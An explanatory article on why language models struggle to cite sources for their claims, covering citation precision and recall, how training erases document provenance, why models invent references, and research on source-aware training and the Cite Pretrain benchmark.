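# Why language models struggle to cite a source for every claim, and whether a watchdog model can do it for them

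## What does it mean for a language model to cite a source?

A language model is a computer program that continues text, so when given a question, it produces an answer. Many people now use products built around language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look things up where they once used a search engine. A search engine returns a list of pages, so its users can see which page each piece of information is on. A language model returns prose, which doesn't by itself show readers where to find the information. A citation is a pointer from a statement in that prose to a document. The document and the statement can be related in several ways, and the meaning of the citation depends on how they are related.

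### Tokens, weights and the prompt

Language models handle text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word breaks into several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "Marie Curie was born in", a well-trained model gives "Warsaw" a high probability and "Lisbon" a very low one. To write an answer, the program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until it picks a token that marks the end.

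In symbols, the model computes P(next token | tokens so far; θ), where θ stands for the weights, the numbers (billions of them, in large models) that are set during training and determine what the model outputs. The training program goes through an enormous collection of documents, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that really comes next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Facts enter the weights along the way, because a model that has absorbed Curie's birthplace predicts text about her better. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) points out that the objective is only to predict the next word, and whether the text is true plays no explicit part in it.

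The "tokens so far" begin with the prompt, which is all the text the model is given before it starts to answer: instructions, the user's question, and any documents someone has added. A document can therefore affect an answer either by having shaped the weights during training, perhaps years earlier, or by being in the prompt.

If a user asks where Marie Curie was born and supplies nothing else, the model can only answer from its weights. What a model can state in this way is called its parametric knowledge. The prompt might also contain an encyclopedia page about her. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical layout for such a prompt: an instruction, a handful of numbered and titled passages of about 100 words each, and then the question. The model puts the number of a passage after each sentence it writes. When the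 system searches for the passages itself before the model answers, this is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model still computes its answer with its weights and can still draw on its parametric knowledge, so it may answer correctly without using the page, even when the page contains the answer.

Most research has focused on attributing text to documents supplied in the prompt. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and counted 126 approaches that draw on outside documents and 25 that try to attribute information stored in the model's weights.

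### Claims

A claim is one statement in an answer that can be true or false on its own. Take this short answer:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, and in 1911 she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

It has two sentences and five claims:

1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
2. Marie Curie was born in 1867.
3. Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie.
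4. Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Henri Becquerel.
5. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911.

Any one of these could be wrong while the other four were right. The split takes some judgement, since claim 3 could be divided further into the year, the field and the partner, and a finer split changes every percentage computed from it. The list also replaces "she" with a name. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) requires this step before anyone compares a statement with a source. In its example, about the Beatles guitarist George Harrison, a reader cannot check "He was 25 years old" because "he" might be anyone, and still cannot check "George Harrison was 25 years old" because it gives no date.

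Researchers disagree about whether every claim needs a citation. *Citation* (Huang and Chang, 2023) would exempt general knowledge, such as the fact that the Earth revolves around the Sun. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) calls for a source for every statement about the external world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because generated statements may be wrong and what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. The stricter rule is at least easier to apply, since nobody has to decide what counts as general knowledge.

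### Support, use and origin

A document supports a claim if someone who accepts the document must accept the claim. Researchers also call this entailment. The usual test comes from Rashkin and colleagues, who call their standard "attributable to identified sources". A claim s meets the standard with respect to a source P if an ordinary listener would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". In the Harrison example, P is a paragraph that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't give his age, but it supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, because the listener can do the subtraction. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the reliability of P out of the standard, so an unreliable page still supports any errors it contains.

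A document can also affect what the model writes. A model uses a document in its prompt if removing the document would change its answer. The origin of a claim is the set of training documents without which the model would not have made the claim.

One example shows how the three differ. A model writes that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911, which it learned from a forum post during training. The prompt contains a newspaper article about her, but deleting the article would not change a word of the answer. A citation after the sentence points to an encyclopedia page that gives the prize and the year. The forum post is the origin of the claim, the encyclopedia page supports it, and the model used no document to write it. A reader who follows the citation will find the fact confirmed, but may also conclude that the system takes its facts from encyclopedias, and so trust a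 later claim that it learned from a mistaken forum post.

Researchers use several sets of terms for this distinction. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls support "corroborative" attribution and origin "contributive" attribution. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation "correct" if the cited document supports the statement, and "faithful" only if the document was also among those retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. In the paper's example, a prompt includes a document that contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". One model reads the answer in the document and cites it. Another writes the answer from its weights, then cites the document because the words match. The two outputs are identical, so a reader can't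 tell from the answer and its citation which of the two happened.

To find out, researchers have to change the prompt. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a model with 7 billion weights who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited the article on Ledger. They then copied four words, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of another passage, a plot summary of a Batman television episode, and ran the model again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the plot summary, even though the article on Ledger was still in the prompt. This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. The experiment shows that a citation can follow matching words, but not where the answer came from, since the model may well have used the Ledger article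 both times.

That second matter, whether the model used a document, can be tested as the definition suggests, by removing the document and seeing what changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) scores systems this way, separately from whether their citations match the expected documents. But this test can miss a document the model used if the same information is available elsewhere. If two passages both give 1911 as the year of Curie's second prize, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. The answer may also stay the same if the year is in the model's weights, even when the model took it from the passage. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, therefore alter the documents instead of deleting them. They replace a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages and ask the question again. If 1911 is changed to 1937 everywhere, a model that answers "1937" has relied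 on the passages, and one that still answers "1911" has relied on its weights.

In six open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights, 1.2% to 15.7% of claims came from the weights, and within one family of models the share tended to rise with size. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of these claims still carried a citation. The rates deserve some caution because a model may read a passage and still not repeat an absurd date from it, which the test counts as an answer from the weights. On one model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and 16.3% when it was more than a century away. Nobody ran the test on models as large as those the big commercial services offer.

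Origin is even harder to establish, because the redundancy is so much greater. Many web pages give Curie's birthplace. If one were removed from the training data and the model retrained, it would almost certainly still answer "Warsaw". So the origin of a well-known fact is seldom a single document, and Huang and Chang make the more general point that many pieces of training data typically influence any one output. Finding a document that resembles the answer doesn't establish that it caused the answer. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that searches the 3.2 billion training documents of one open model for word-for-word matches with its answers. They warn that a match is neither evidence that the document caused the answer nor a citation in support of it. *DataDignity* (2026), which ranks candidate source documents for a given answer, similarly warns that a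 high rank is evidence of support but not proof of cause. Conversely, Worledge and colleagues note that methods that estimate influence sometimes pick out training documents whose content has nothing to do with the answer.

Which relation matters depends on who is asking. A reader who wants to check a fact needs only a source that supports it. Authors who want credit need to know whether the model drew on their work, in the prompt or in training, and agreement with their work is not enough to show that. An auditor who has to find out why a model produced a false or harmful statement needs the statement's origin, or at least the document in the prompt that led to it. Some people need more than one of these. In the legal example of Worledge and colleagues, a generated document must agree with local law, and its users must also know which training documents it borrows from. Silvello (2026),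 in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, names verification, credit and provenance as the three functions of scholarly citation, and finds that work on citation by language models has dealt almost entirely with verification.

### Citation precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well the citations in an answer do as support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Suppose a model attaches six citations to the five claims about Marie Curie (the documents are invented for the example):

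| Claim | Cited document | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Born in Warsaw | Encyclopedia entry on Marie Curie | Yes |
| 2. Born in 1867 | Encyclopedia entry on Marie Curie | Yes |
| 2. Born in 1867 | Guide to Warsaw that mentions her birth there but no year | No |
| 3. Shared the 1903 prize with Pierre Curie | List of the 1903 Nobel laureates | Yes |
| 3. Shared the 1903 prize with Pierre Curie | Short life of Pierre Curie that mentions the prize he shared with his wife | Yes |
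| 4. Shared the 1903 prize with Henri Becquerel | The same life of Pierre Curie, which leaves Becquerel out | No |
| 5. Won the 1911 prize in Chemistry | None | – |

Four of the six citations support their claims, so precision is 4/6, or 67%. Claims 1, 2 and 3 have full support, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. All five claims are true, but precision and recall don't measure truth. Claim 4 lacks full support even though the list of laureates includes Becquerel, because the model attached that list to the adjacent claim.

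Precision and recall are each easy to raise at the expense of the other. An answer that cited every page on the internet after every claim would have high recall but very low precision. One that cited only the encyclopedia, for claim 1, would have 100% precision but 20% recall. Researchers therefore report both, or their harmonic mean, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 63% for the answer in the table.

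Published figures are comparable only if they count the same things. Liu, Zhang and Liang scored whole sentences, although they noted that one sentence may hold several claims. Under their rules, a document that supports part of a sentence counts towards precision only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does so alone. In the Curie answer, the encyclopedia entry fully supports the first sentence, so the guide to Warsaw does not count. The second sentence fails because nothing supports the 1911 prize, so neither of its documents counts. Scored this way, the answer has a recall of 50% (one sentence in two) and a precision of 25% (one cited document in four). *ALiiCE* (2024) objects that sentence scoring can treat a reasonable citation for one claim as redundant because another document supports the whole sentence.

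Liu, Zhang and Liang had 34 people make these judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with an entailment model, a program trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and reported that its judgements correlated strongly with human ones. This made it practical to score thousands of answers, though *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey of the field, still treats human evaluation as the gold standard. A watchdog model, which checks another model's claims against a fixed collection of documents, has to make the same judgement of support without human help.

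## Why does a transformer not record where it learned a fact?

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Training adjusts those weights until the model predicts text well, but it does not record which document each fact came from. Following a few documents through one training step shows where that information is lost.

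### One training step

The source of each text is usually known before training. Most large collections of training text come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the address of each page is readily available, as Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) note in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. FineWeb-Edu, the collection that Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) used for their experiments in *Beyond URLs*, stores the address in a separate field next to the text. Ordinary training uses only the text, so an encyclopedia entry and a forum post reach the model in the same form, as strings of tokens.

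The training program joins these strings end to end, with a special token at each boundary, and cuts the result into windows of equal length. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used windows of 512 tokens, and Fan and colleagues used windows of 4,096. One window might hold the end of a recipe, a short biography of Marie Curie and the start of a football report. The program processes many windows, together called a batch, before each change to the weights. Fan and colleagues used batches of 504 windows, or 2.06 million tokens.

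For every token in the batch, the model computes a probability from the tokens before it, and the program turns that probability into a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log₂ P(the token that really comes next)

If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 1/4 after "Marie Curie was born in", the loss is 2 bits, and if the probability is 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. The formula has no term for the source. The same words after the same preceding tokens have the same loss whether they come from an encyclopedia or a forum.

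The program then works out, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. This is the gradient. Every document in the batch contributes a gradient of its own, and the program adds them up before it changes anything:

new weight = old weight − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Here g₁ to gₙ are the gradients of the n documents for this weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Call −η × g₁ the push of the first document. With invented numbers for a single weight, two quite different batches can look like this:

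| Batch | First push | Second push | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry and forum post | +0.3 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Newspaper article and school essay | +0.4 | +0.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

You can't tell from a weight of 2.8 which batch produced it. Even if you know that the two batches changed the weight by 0.8 in total, you can't work out how much each one contributed, because infinitely many pairs of numbers add up to 0.8.

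For a single step, the problem is easier than the toy example makes it look. A real model has billions of weights, so each step leaves billions of sums. An investigator with the weights from just before and just after the step, and a list of candidate documents, could compute each candidate's push on every weight and look for a combination that fits. But the finished model contains only the combined result of all the steps. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on two passes through C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens. In batches of 2.06 million tokens, that would take about 155,000 steps. The pushes at each step depend on the weights at that moment, so the same document would have pushed differently a day earlier. Common training algorithms mix the batches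 further because they scale each step by running averages of past gradients.

A developer could in principle store the change that each training passage makes to each weight. The C4 dataset contains 365 million passages, so for a model with 8 billion weights the record would hold about 3 × 10¹⁸ numbers. A log of which documents were in each batch would take far less storage, but it would show only when the model was trained on each document, not what it learned from it.

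### Where a fact is stored

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. The attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, so the prediction after "born in" can depend on "Curie". The feed-forward network then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts apply the same weights to every sentence the model processes.

Suppose two facts about Curie share two weights, a = 3 and b = 1. The model's score for "Warsaw" as her birthplace is a + b = 4, and its score for "1867" as her birth year is a − b = 2. Each fact depends on both weights, so changing a to correct the birthplace also changes the score for the year. Because the birthplace has no separate location in the weights, there is also nowhere beside it to record its source.

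Allen-Zhu and Li offer some evidence that real models store facts in this spread-out way. They trained transformers on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. When they removed the feed-forward networks and trained for long enough, the models still stored nearly the same amount per weight, so feed-forward networks can't be the only place where models store facts. When they rounded each weight to 8 bits, the models lost no knowledge, even though about 2 of those 8 bits were knowledge. They concluded that a model must pack its knowledge very compactly across all its layers. They inferred this from the total amount stored, which doesn't show where any particular fact is.

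Huang and Chang note that a language model has no equivalent of a search engine's index, which lists the pages that contain a given word. But even a perfect index could not identify a single origin for a well-known fact, because so many documents repeat it. Suppose 300 training documents give Curie's birthplace, each adds 0.02 to the score for "Warsaw", and the model answers "Warsaw" whenever the score is at least 2. The total is 6, and removing any one document lowers it to 5.98, which doesn't change the answer. The answer changes only if at least 201 documents are missing, no matter which ones. Any 100 of the documents are therefore an equally good origin for the claim, and no single document belongs to every such set.

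Documents that don't state a fact can also contribute to a model's answer about it. Chang and colleagues estimated which C4 passages most influenced their model's answers to factual questions. For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and about another 40% only matched at least part of one of the names. For example, the model correctly said that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The method only estimates influence, and some of the passages it picked were plainly irrelevant. But the model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. In that case, thousands of documents about Ethiopians contributed to the answer, perhaps without any of them mentioning Shumye's death, and the model has no source to cite.

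### How much room would the sources take?

Perhaps a model could memorise its sources along with its facts. The arithmetic below considers whether it has room for both, as an illustration rather than a measurement.

Naming one of C4's 365 million passages takes log₂(365,000,000) bits, or about 28. If the identifiers are arbitrary, like serial numbers in random order, the model can't work them out from the text and must store each one, which takes about 10 billion bits in total.

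Researchers have estimated how much a model can hold by training small models on data of known size until they can absorb no more. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models stored 2 bits per weight if training presented each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit if it presented each fact 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings of tokens, which contain no pattern to learn and leave a model nothing to do but memorise. They arrived at about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two studies together as a range of 2 to 4 bits, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured less than 0.8 bits in another family of transformers trained on random labels. For a model with 8 billion weights, the estimates give:

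| Estimate | Bits per weight | Total capacity (billion bits) | Share taken by C4 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 29 | 36% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 16 | 65% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 8 | 130% |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.78 | 6.3 | 165% |

So the identifiers might fit, but on three of the four estimates they would take up most of the model's capacity or exceed it. The table probably overstates how much the model can store. Chang and colleagues trained their model on each passage only twice, so it would have been trained on each identifier twice rather than 100 times. The capacities that Morris and colleagues list for random strings also come from models with at most 6.9 million weights, about a thousandth of the size assumed here.

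The storage problem is much worse for current training collections. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that learned from 15 trillion tokens. If its documents were as long on average as C4's passages, there were about 34 billion of them. Each identifier would take 35 bits, and the whole set would take 1.2 trillion bits, or 150 bits per weight. Computers commonly store a weight in 16 or 32 bits. At a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight, a model would need about 330 billion weights to store the identifiers alone.

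The identifiers would also have to be attached to particular claims. In Allen-Zhu and Li's dataset of biographies, a birthplace is one of 200 cities, which takes less than 8 bits to store. One 28-bit identifier is more than three times as large as the birthplace itself, and a list of identifiers for all 300 documents that state it would be about a thousand times as large.

Identifiers don't have to be arbitrary, though. A web address often contains words from the page's title, so a model that remembers the content can predict part of the address. The website's name alone would take far fewer bits and still be useful to a reader. Allen-Zhu and Li even found that a label can save space. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, their models' capacity for useful facts fell to a twentieth. When each useful document began with a special token, much like the name of a reliable website,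 it fell only by half. Limited capacity therefore prevents a model of ordinary size from keeping an exact record of every document, but it doesn't explain why models fail to remember even roughly where they learned a fact.

### Why a model invents references

A model asked for a reference still produces one, because it writes references the same way it writes any other text. It picks a likely surname, then a likely initial, a likely year and a title made of likely words. It doesn't look the result up in a catalogue. The model reproduces the form of a reference almost perfectly because that form occurs millions of times in training text, but the details of a particular reference may occur only once or twice.

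Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular models without web search for the title of the first author's doctoral dissertation. The models gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007, and placed them at Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT. All three sounded like machine learning dissertations, but none was right, and the true year was 2001. By contrast, models seldom get the title of Einstein's dissertation wrong, because so many documents repeat it.

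The paper turns this contrast into a lower bound on errors. It considers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where knowing one answer doesn't help with another. Let N be the number of training examples, and let the singleton rate be the share of examples whose question appears exactly once in the training data. Then with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

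E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies, and ordinary training tends to make it small. If 20% of 100 million birthday examples are singletons, the second term is 0.5% and the third is 1.5%, so the model gets at least about 18% minus δ of birthdays wrong.

Singletons indicate how much is missing from a sample. By an estimate Alan Turing devised, if a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, roughly a fifth of the next batch will probably be birthdays that the sample doesn't contain. The model can't have learned these birthdays, but it supplies a date anyway because the text it learned from nearly always follows "was born on" with one. The model may also get facts that do appear once wrong, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store even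 facts with 100 exposures much less efficiently than facts with 1,000.

The page numbers of a little-known article are arbitrary in this way, and its title largely is too. An earlier paper on the same kind of bound, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), gave references to non-existent articles as its first example of false information from language models. The bound doesn't make invented references inevitable, because it applies to a model fresh from training on raw text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid errors by answering a fixed list of questions and replying "I don't know" to all others.

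Developers train their models further after that first stage, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to judge models work against this. These tests usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of getting a title right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores none. Of ten widely used tests they looked at, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. This explains why guessing might persist, but the paper doesn't measure how much of the fabrication these incentives cause.

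Models do recall some references correctly. *EconCausal* (2025) gave 19 models the settings of 68 published findings in economics and finance, without the papers' names or access to search tools, and asked for each paper's title, journal and at least one author. Closed commercial models got all three right in 22.7% of cases on average, and open models in 0.6%. Naming the paper correctly was not consistently related to predicting its finding correctly, as one would expect if models learn findings and references separately. Even a correct reference doesn't show that the model learned the finding from the paper itself, since it may have learned both from another work's bibliography or a news report.

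### What traces remain

Training does not erase every sign of where a model's knowledge came from. Two studies from 2025 found that models keep traces of *when* they learned things.

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) further trained a model with 1 billion weights on facts about famous people, whose names they had replaced with made-up ones. They divided the people into six groups and trained the model on one group at a time. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, the numbers the model computes inside its layers as it processes a text. The classifier could tell people in the first group from people in the sixth more than 90% of the time, including people it had not seen before. In a version with two groups, the researchers taught the model itself to report which group a name belonged to, and it was right about 80% of the time, compared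 with 50% for guessing.

This is a kind of record of origin, which the model wasn't trained to keep. But it indicates when the model learned about a person, while a citation has to identify a document. When the researchers put every person in both groups and varied only which questions about them appeared in each, the classifier could tell when the model had seen a particular question only about 60% of the time. They also trained models for another 30 passes on data from all the groups mixed together. The signal for people weakened to about 63% in the main version of the experiment, and the signal for individual questions disappeared. Ordinary training mixes its documents from the start. The experiment also used small models and trained them on neatly separated blocks of data, which a web collection doesn't have.

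*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on shuffled data tended to give slightly higher probabilities to texts they had seen later in training. The study used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose training order is known. The pattern was strong enough to identify models that other people had derived from them. In all but six of more than 40 such models, the odds of so strong a correlation between training order and probability arising by chance were at most about one in 100 million. But the test has to combine a great many texts, because the probability of any single text is too noisy to show when the model saw it. Later documents also weaken the traces of earlier ones.

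Whether a document was in a model's training data is a simpler question than which document taught the model a fact. Morris and colleagues trained models of many sizes and measured how well an outsider could answer the simpler question from the model's probabilities. This became harder as the training data grew relative to the model. From that trend, they predict that most modern models have trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average text was included. If so, a model's probabilities will rarely identify the document behind a claim, although methods with access to the weights and the training data may do better.

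### Is the obstacle architectural?

People often say that language models can't cite their sources because of their architecture. The architecture of a model is the arrangement of its computations, in this case layers of attention heads and feed-forward networks. Several of the obstacles lie elsewhere:

| Obstacle | Where it lies | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The training text omits the document's address | Data preparation | Adding an identifier to the text |
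| Unrelated documents share a window | Data preparation | Blocking attention between documents |
| The loss gives no credit for naming a source | Training objective | Scoring the identifier as well as the text |
| One update combines a whole batch | Training algorithm | Separate weights or records for separate documents |
| Facts share weights, and there is no index | Architecture | A separate store that the model can consult |
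| Tests reward guessing | Later training and evaluation | Penalties for wrong answers |

The first three are choices that developers could change now. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, put an identifier into each training document and taught a model to produce it with its answers, with almost no change to the architecture. They blame the unreliable citations of current models on standard training, which neglects attribution. They also found that when documents were packed into the same window and the model could attend to neighbouring ones, it gave facts the wrong document's identifier, so they had to block that attention.

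Putting the source into the training text does not by itself teach a model to name it. Gao and colleagues placed the website's name before each document to make training more efficient, and one of their models matched ordinary training with 33% less data. But they left the name out of the loss, because scoring it had slightly hurt the model's performance in early trials. A model trained this way learns to use a source it is given but gets no practice in naming one. Fan and colleagues put the address after the text and counted its tokens in the loss, so the model had to predict it. Its average score on general tests was 46.8, against 46.7 for ordinary training. Learning to predict addresses did not lower the average score, but a developer who cares only about general performance has little reason to train for it.

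Any network that trains all its weights on batches of documents adds up gradients as a transformer does. The tendency to invent details isn't specific to transformers either, because the bound of Kalai and colleagues applies to any model that fits its probabilities to the text it has seen, even if it isn't a transformer and doesn't predict the next word.

The architecture contributes shared weights and the lack of any index, which is why nobody can inspect a finished transformer and find where a claim came from. A transformer can still learn to name a plausible source, because an identifier is a string of tokens, so the architecture is a poor explanation for models' failure to do so. But a transformer that has learned to give identifiers still produces them one likely token at a time, by the same process that produces invented ones, and it has no record to check them against.

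## Can a model be trained to name the documents it learned from?

Khalifa and colleagues say they were the first to study how to train a model to name the documents it learned from. In their method, called source-aware training, they put an identifier into each training document. After training on the documents, the model goes through instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests with good replies. Here each reply answers a question and gives the identifier of a document that supports the answer. This tuning is meant only to get the model to state facts and identifiers it has already learned.

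### Source-aware training on invented biographies

Khalifa and colleagues needed facts that the model couldn't already know and that had only one possible source. They used biographies of invented people to build 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four people. Each fact appeared in only one document. One document has eight sentences about people with the surnames Austin, Brown, Johnston and Goodwin, including "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams". Its identifier is "bro-goo-aus-joh", the first three letters of each surname in random order.

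The model, TinyLlama, had 1.1 billion weights. It trained on all 100,000 documents, but the example questions in the instruction tuning covered only half of them. The main test had 20,000 questions about the other half, so the model had to cite documents it had never practised citing. The program blocked any identifier that wasn't in the collection, so the model could name the wrong document but couldn't invent one.

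The researchers tried putting the identifier at the start of the document, at the end, and after every sentence. In every version they switched off attention between documents that shared a window. With one identifier at the start or the end, the model cited poorly even when it answered well. The researchers explain that when the identifier is at the end, the model learns to predict "bro-goo-aus-joh" from all eight sentences together. A question about Lora Johnston's employer supplies only one of those facts, and the model hasn't been trained to predict the identifier from one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence gives it more training of that kind.

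With the repeated identifier, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those answers. So it gave both the right answer and the right source for about 42% of all questions. A random guess among 100,000 documents would almost never pick the right source.

The model might have guessed the identifiers from the surnames in them. To check, the researchers compared 352,000 pairs of questions about different people with the same surname. If the model had relied on the surname, its ten most likely identifiers would have been much the same for both people, but the two lists overlapped by only 8% on average. The researchers also replaced the identifiers with random eight-digit numbers, which contain no clues, and the model still cited the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers.

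The repeated identifiers increased the number of training tokens by about 80%. They also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose in every version, even without identifiers, because lists of invented facts don't resemble normal writing. It rose most when the identifier followed every sentence.

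Another variant puts the identifier only once, at the end of the document, and trains the model to recite text from the document before giving the identifier. For example, when asked where Joslyn Valdez studied, the model answers "Harvard University", recites the document's next sentence, about someone else's career, and then gives the identifier. This damaged the model's text less and still produced reasonable citations, but it makes every answer longer.

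Both variants also relied on extra copies of each document with the sentences in a different order. Copying the facts into other documents improved the answers but not the citations. Documents with more facts were harder to cite, although the longest had only about eight. A real article may contain hundreds of facts, few of them stated in one short sentence with a fixed form.

### Passive and active indexing on real documents

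In *Cite Pretrain* (2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, Huang, Chen and colleagues moved the experiment to real documents. Their collection had about 392 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages from Common Crawl, scientific papers from arXiv, and fictional documents written after the models' original training data ended.

The researchers used titles as identifiers because models remember titles better than numbers. In a preliminary test, a model with a billion weights read a scientific paper and ranked the possible identifiers. It put the right one first 53.3% of the time after training on titles, but only 2.0% of the time after training on numerical codes that grouped similar papers together. When a web page had no usable title, another language model wrote one.

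Passive indexing, their name for the simple method, adds the title after each stretch of up to 768 tokens and leaves the model to make the connection. Active indexing adds a large amount of practice text, which other language models write from the documents. This text trains the connection in two directions:

- From source to fact, or forward. A question names a title and asks about something in that document, such as how a certain television series fits into the career described in the article "Jack Arnold (director)". A detailed answer follows.
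- From fact to source, or backward. A program collects related passages from two to four documents. A language model then writes a question that needs more than one of them, and an answer that gives a title after each claim.

The forward text came to 1.28 billion tokens and the backward text to 1.47 billion, together about seven times the size of the original collection.

The tests use four sets of questions. ASQA contains factual questions that need long answers drawn from several Wikipedia articles. ELI5 contains questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with web pages as sources. The answers in SciQAG are single facts from scientific papers, and those in RepliQA are single facts from the fictional documents. On ASQA and ELI5, an entailment model checks whether each cited document supports its claim. On SciQAG and RepliQA, a citation counts only if it names the document the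 question came from. That rule is slightly too strict, since in 7% of the RepliQA examples checked, the model cited a different document that also supported the answer.

The table gives citation precision in percent. All rows except the last two are for Qwen-2.5, an open model, with 7 billion weights.

| Training | ASQA | ELI5 | SciQAG | RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
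| Passive indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Title after each fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Active, forward only | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
| Active, backward only | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| Active, both directions | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| Active, both directions, 14 billion weights | 40.9 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4.1 with three examples | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

Repeating the identifier after each fact, which worked on the invented biographies, barely helped on scientific papers. Active indexing in both directions raised precision on the same papers from 2.4% to 32.6%. Most of the gain came from backward practice, as one would expect, because it has the same form as the answers the model must later write. Still, roughly two-thirds of the 7-billion-weight model's citations were wrong. The larger version of Qwen did better on all four sets, but only by about 2 points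 on SciQAG.

GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI, scored 93.0 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers on SciQAG and 0.0 for its citations. The zeros are weaker evidence about GPT-4.1's ability to cite than they appear, because the researchers limited their own models to titles in the collection but couldn't do this with GPT-4.1. It had to produce the exact title unaided, which was impossible for some of the web pages because a language model had written their titles for this benchmark.

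With the extra training, the longest run for a model with 7 billion weights took 320 hours of computing on Nvidia's H200 chips, compared with 43 for passive indexing. Adding seven times the original text is feasible for a collection of 392 million tokens, but for 15 trillion tokens it would mean about 105 trillion more. To avoid this, Khalifa and colleagues suggest applying such training only to sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia.

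The practice text can also be wrong. One sample answer printed in *Cite Pretrain* cites the article on Jack Arnold for the claim that the series *Alias Smith and Jones* aired in the 1950s. The series ran from 1971 to 1973. A model that trains on this answer learns the wrong date and learns to cite a reputable source for it.

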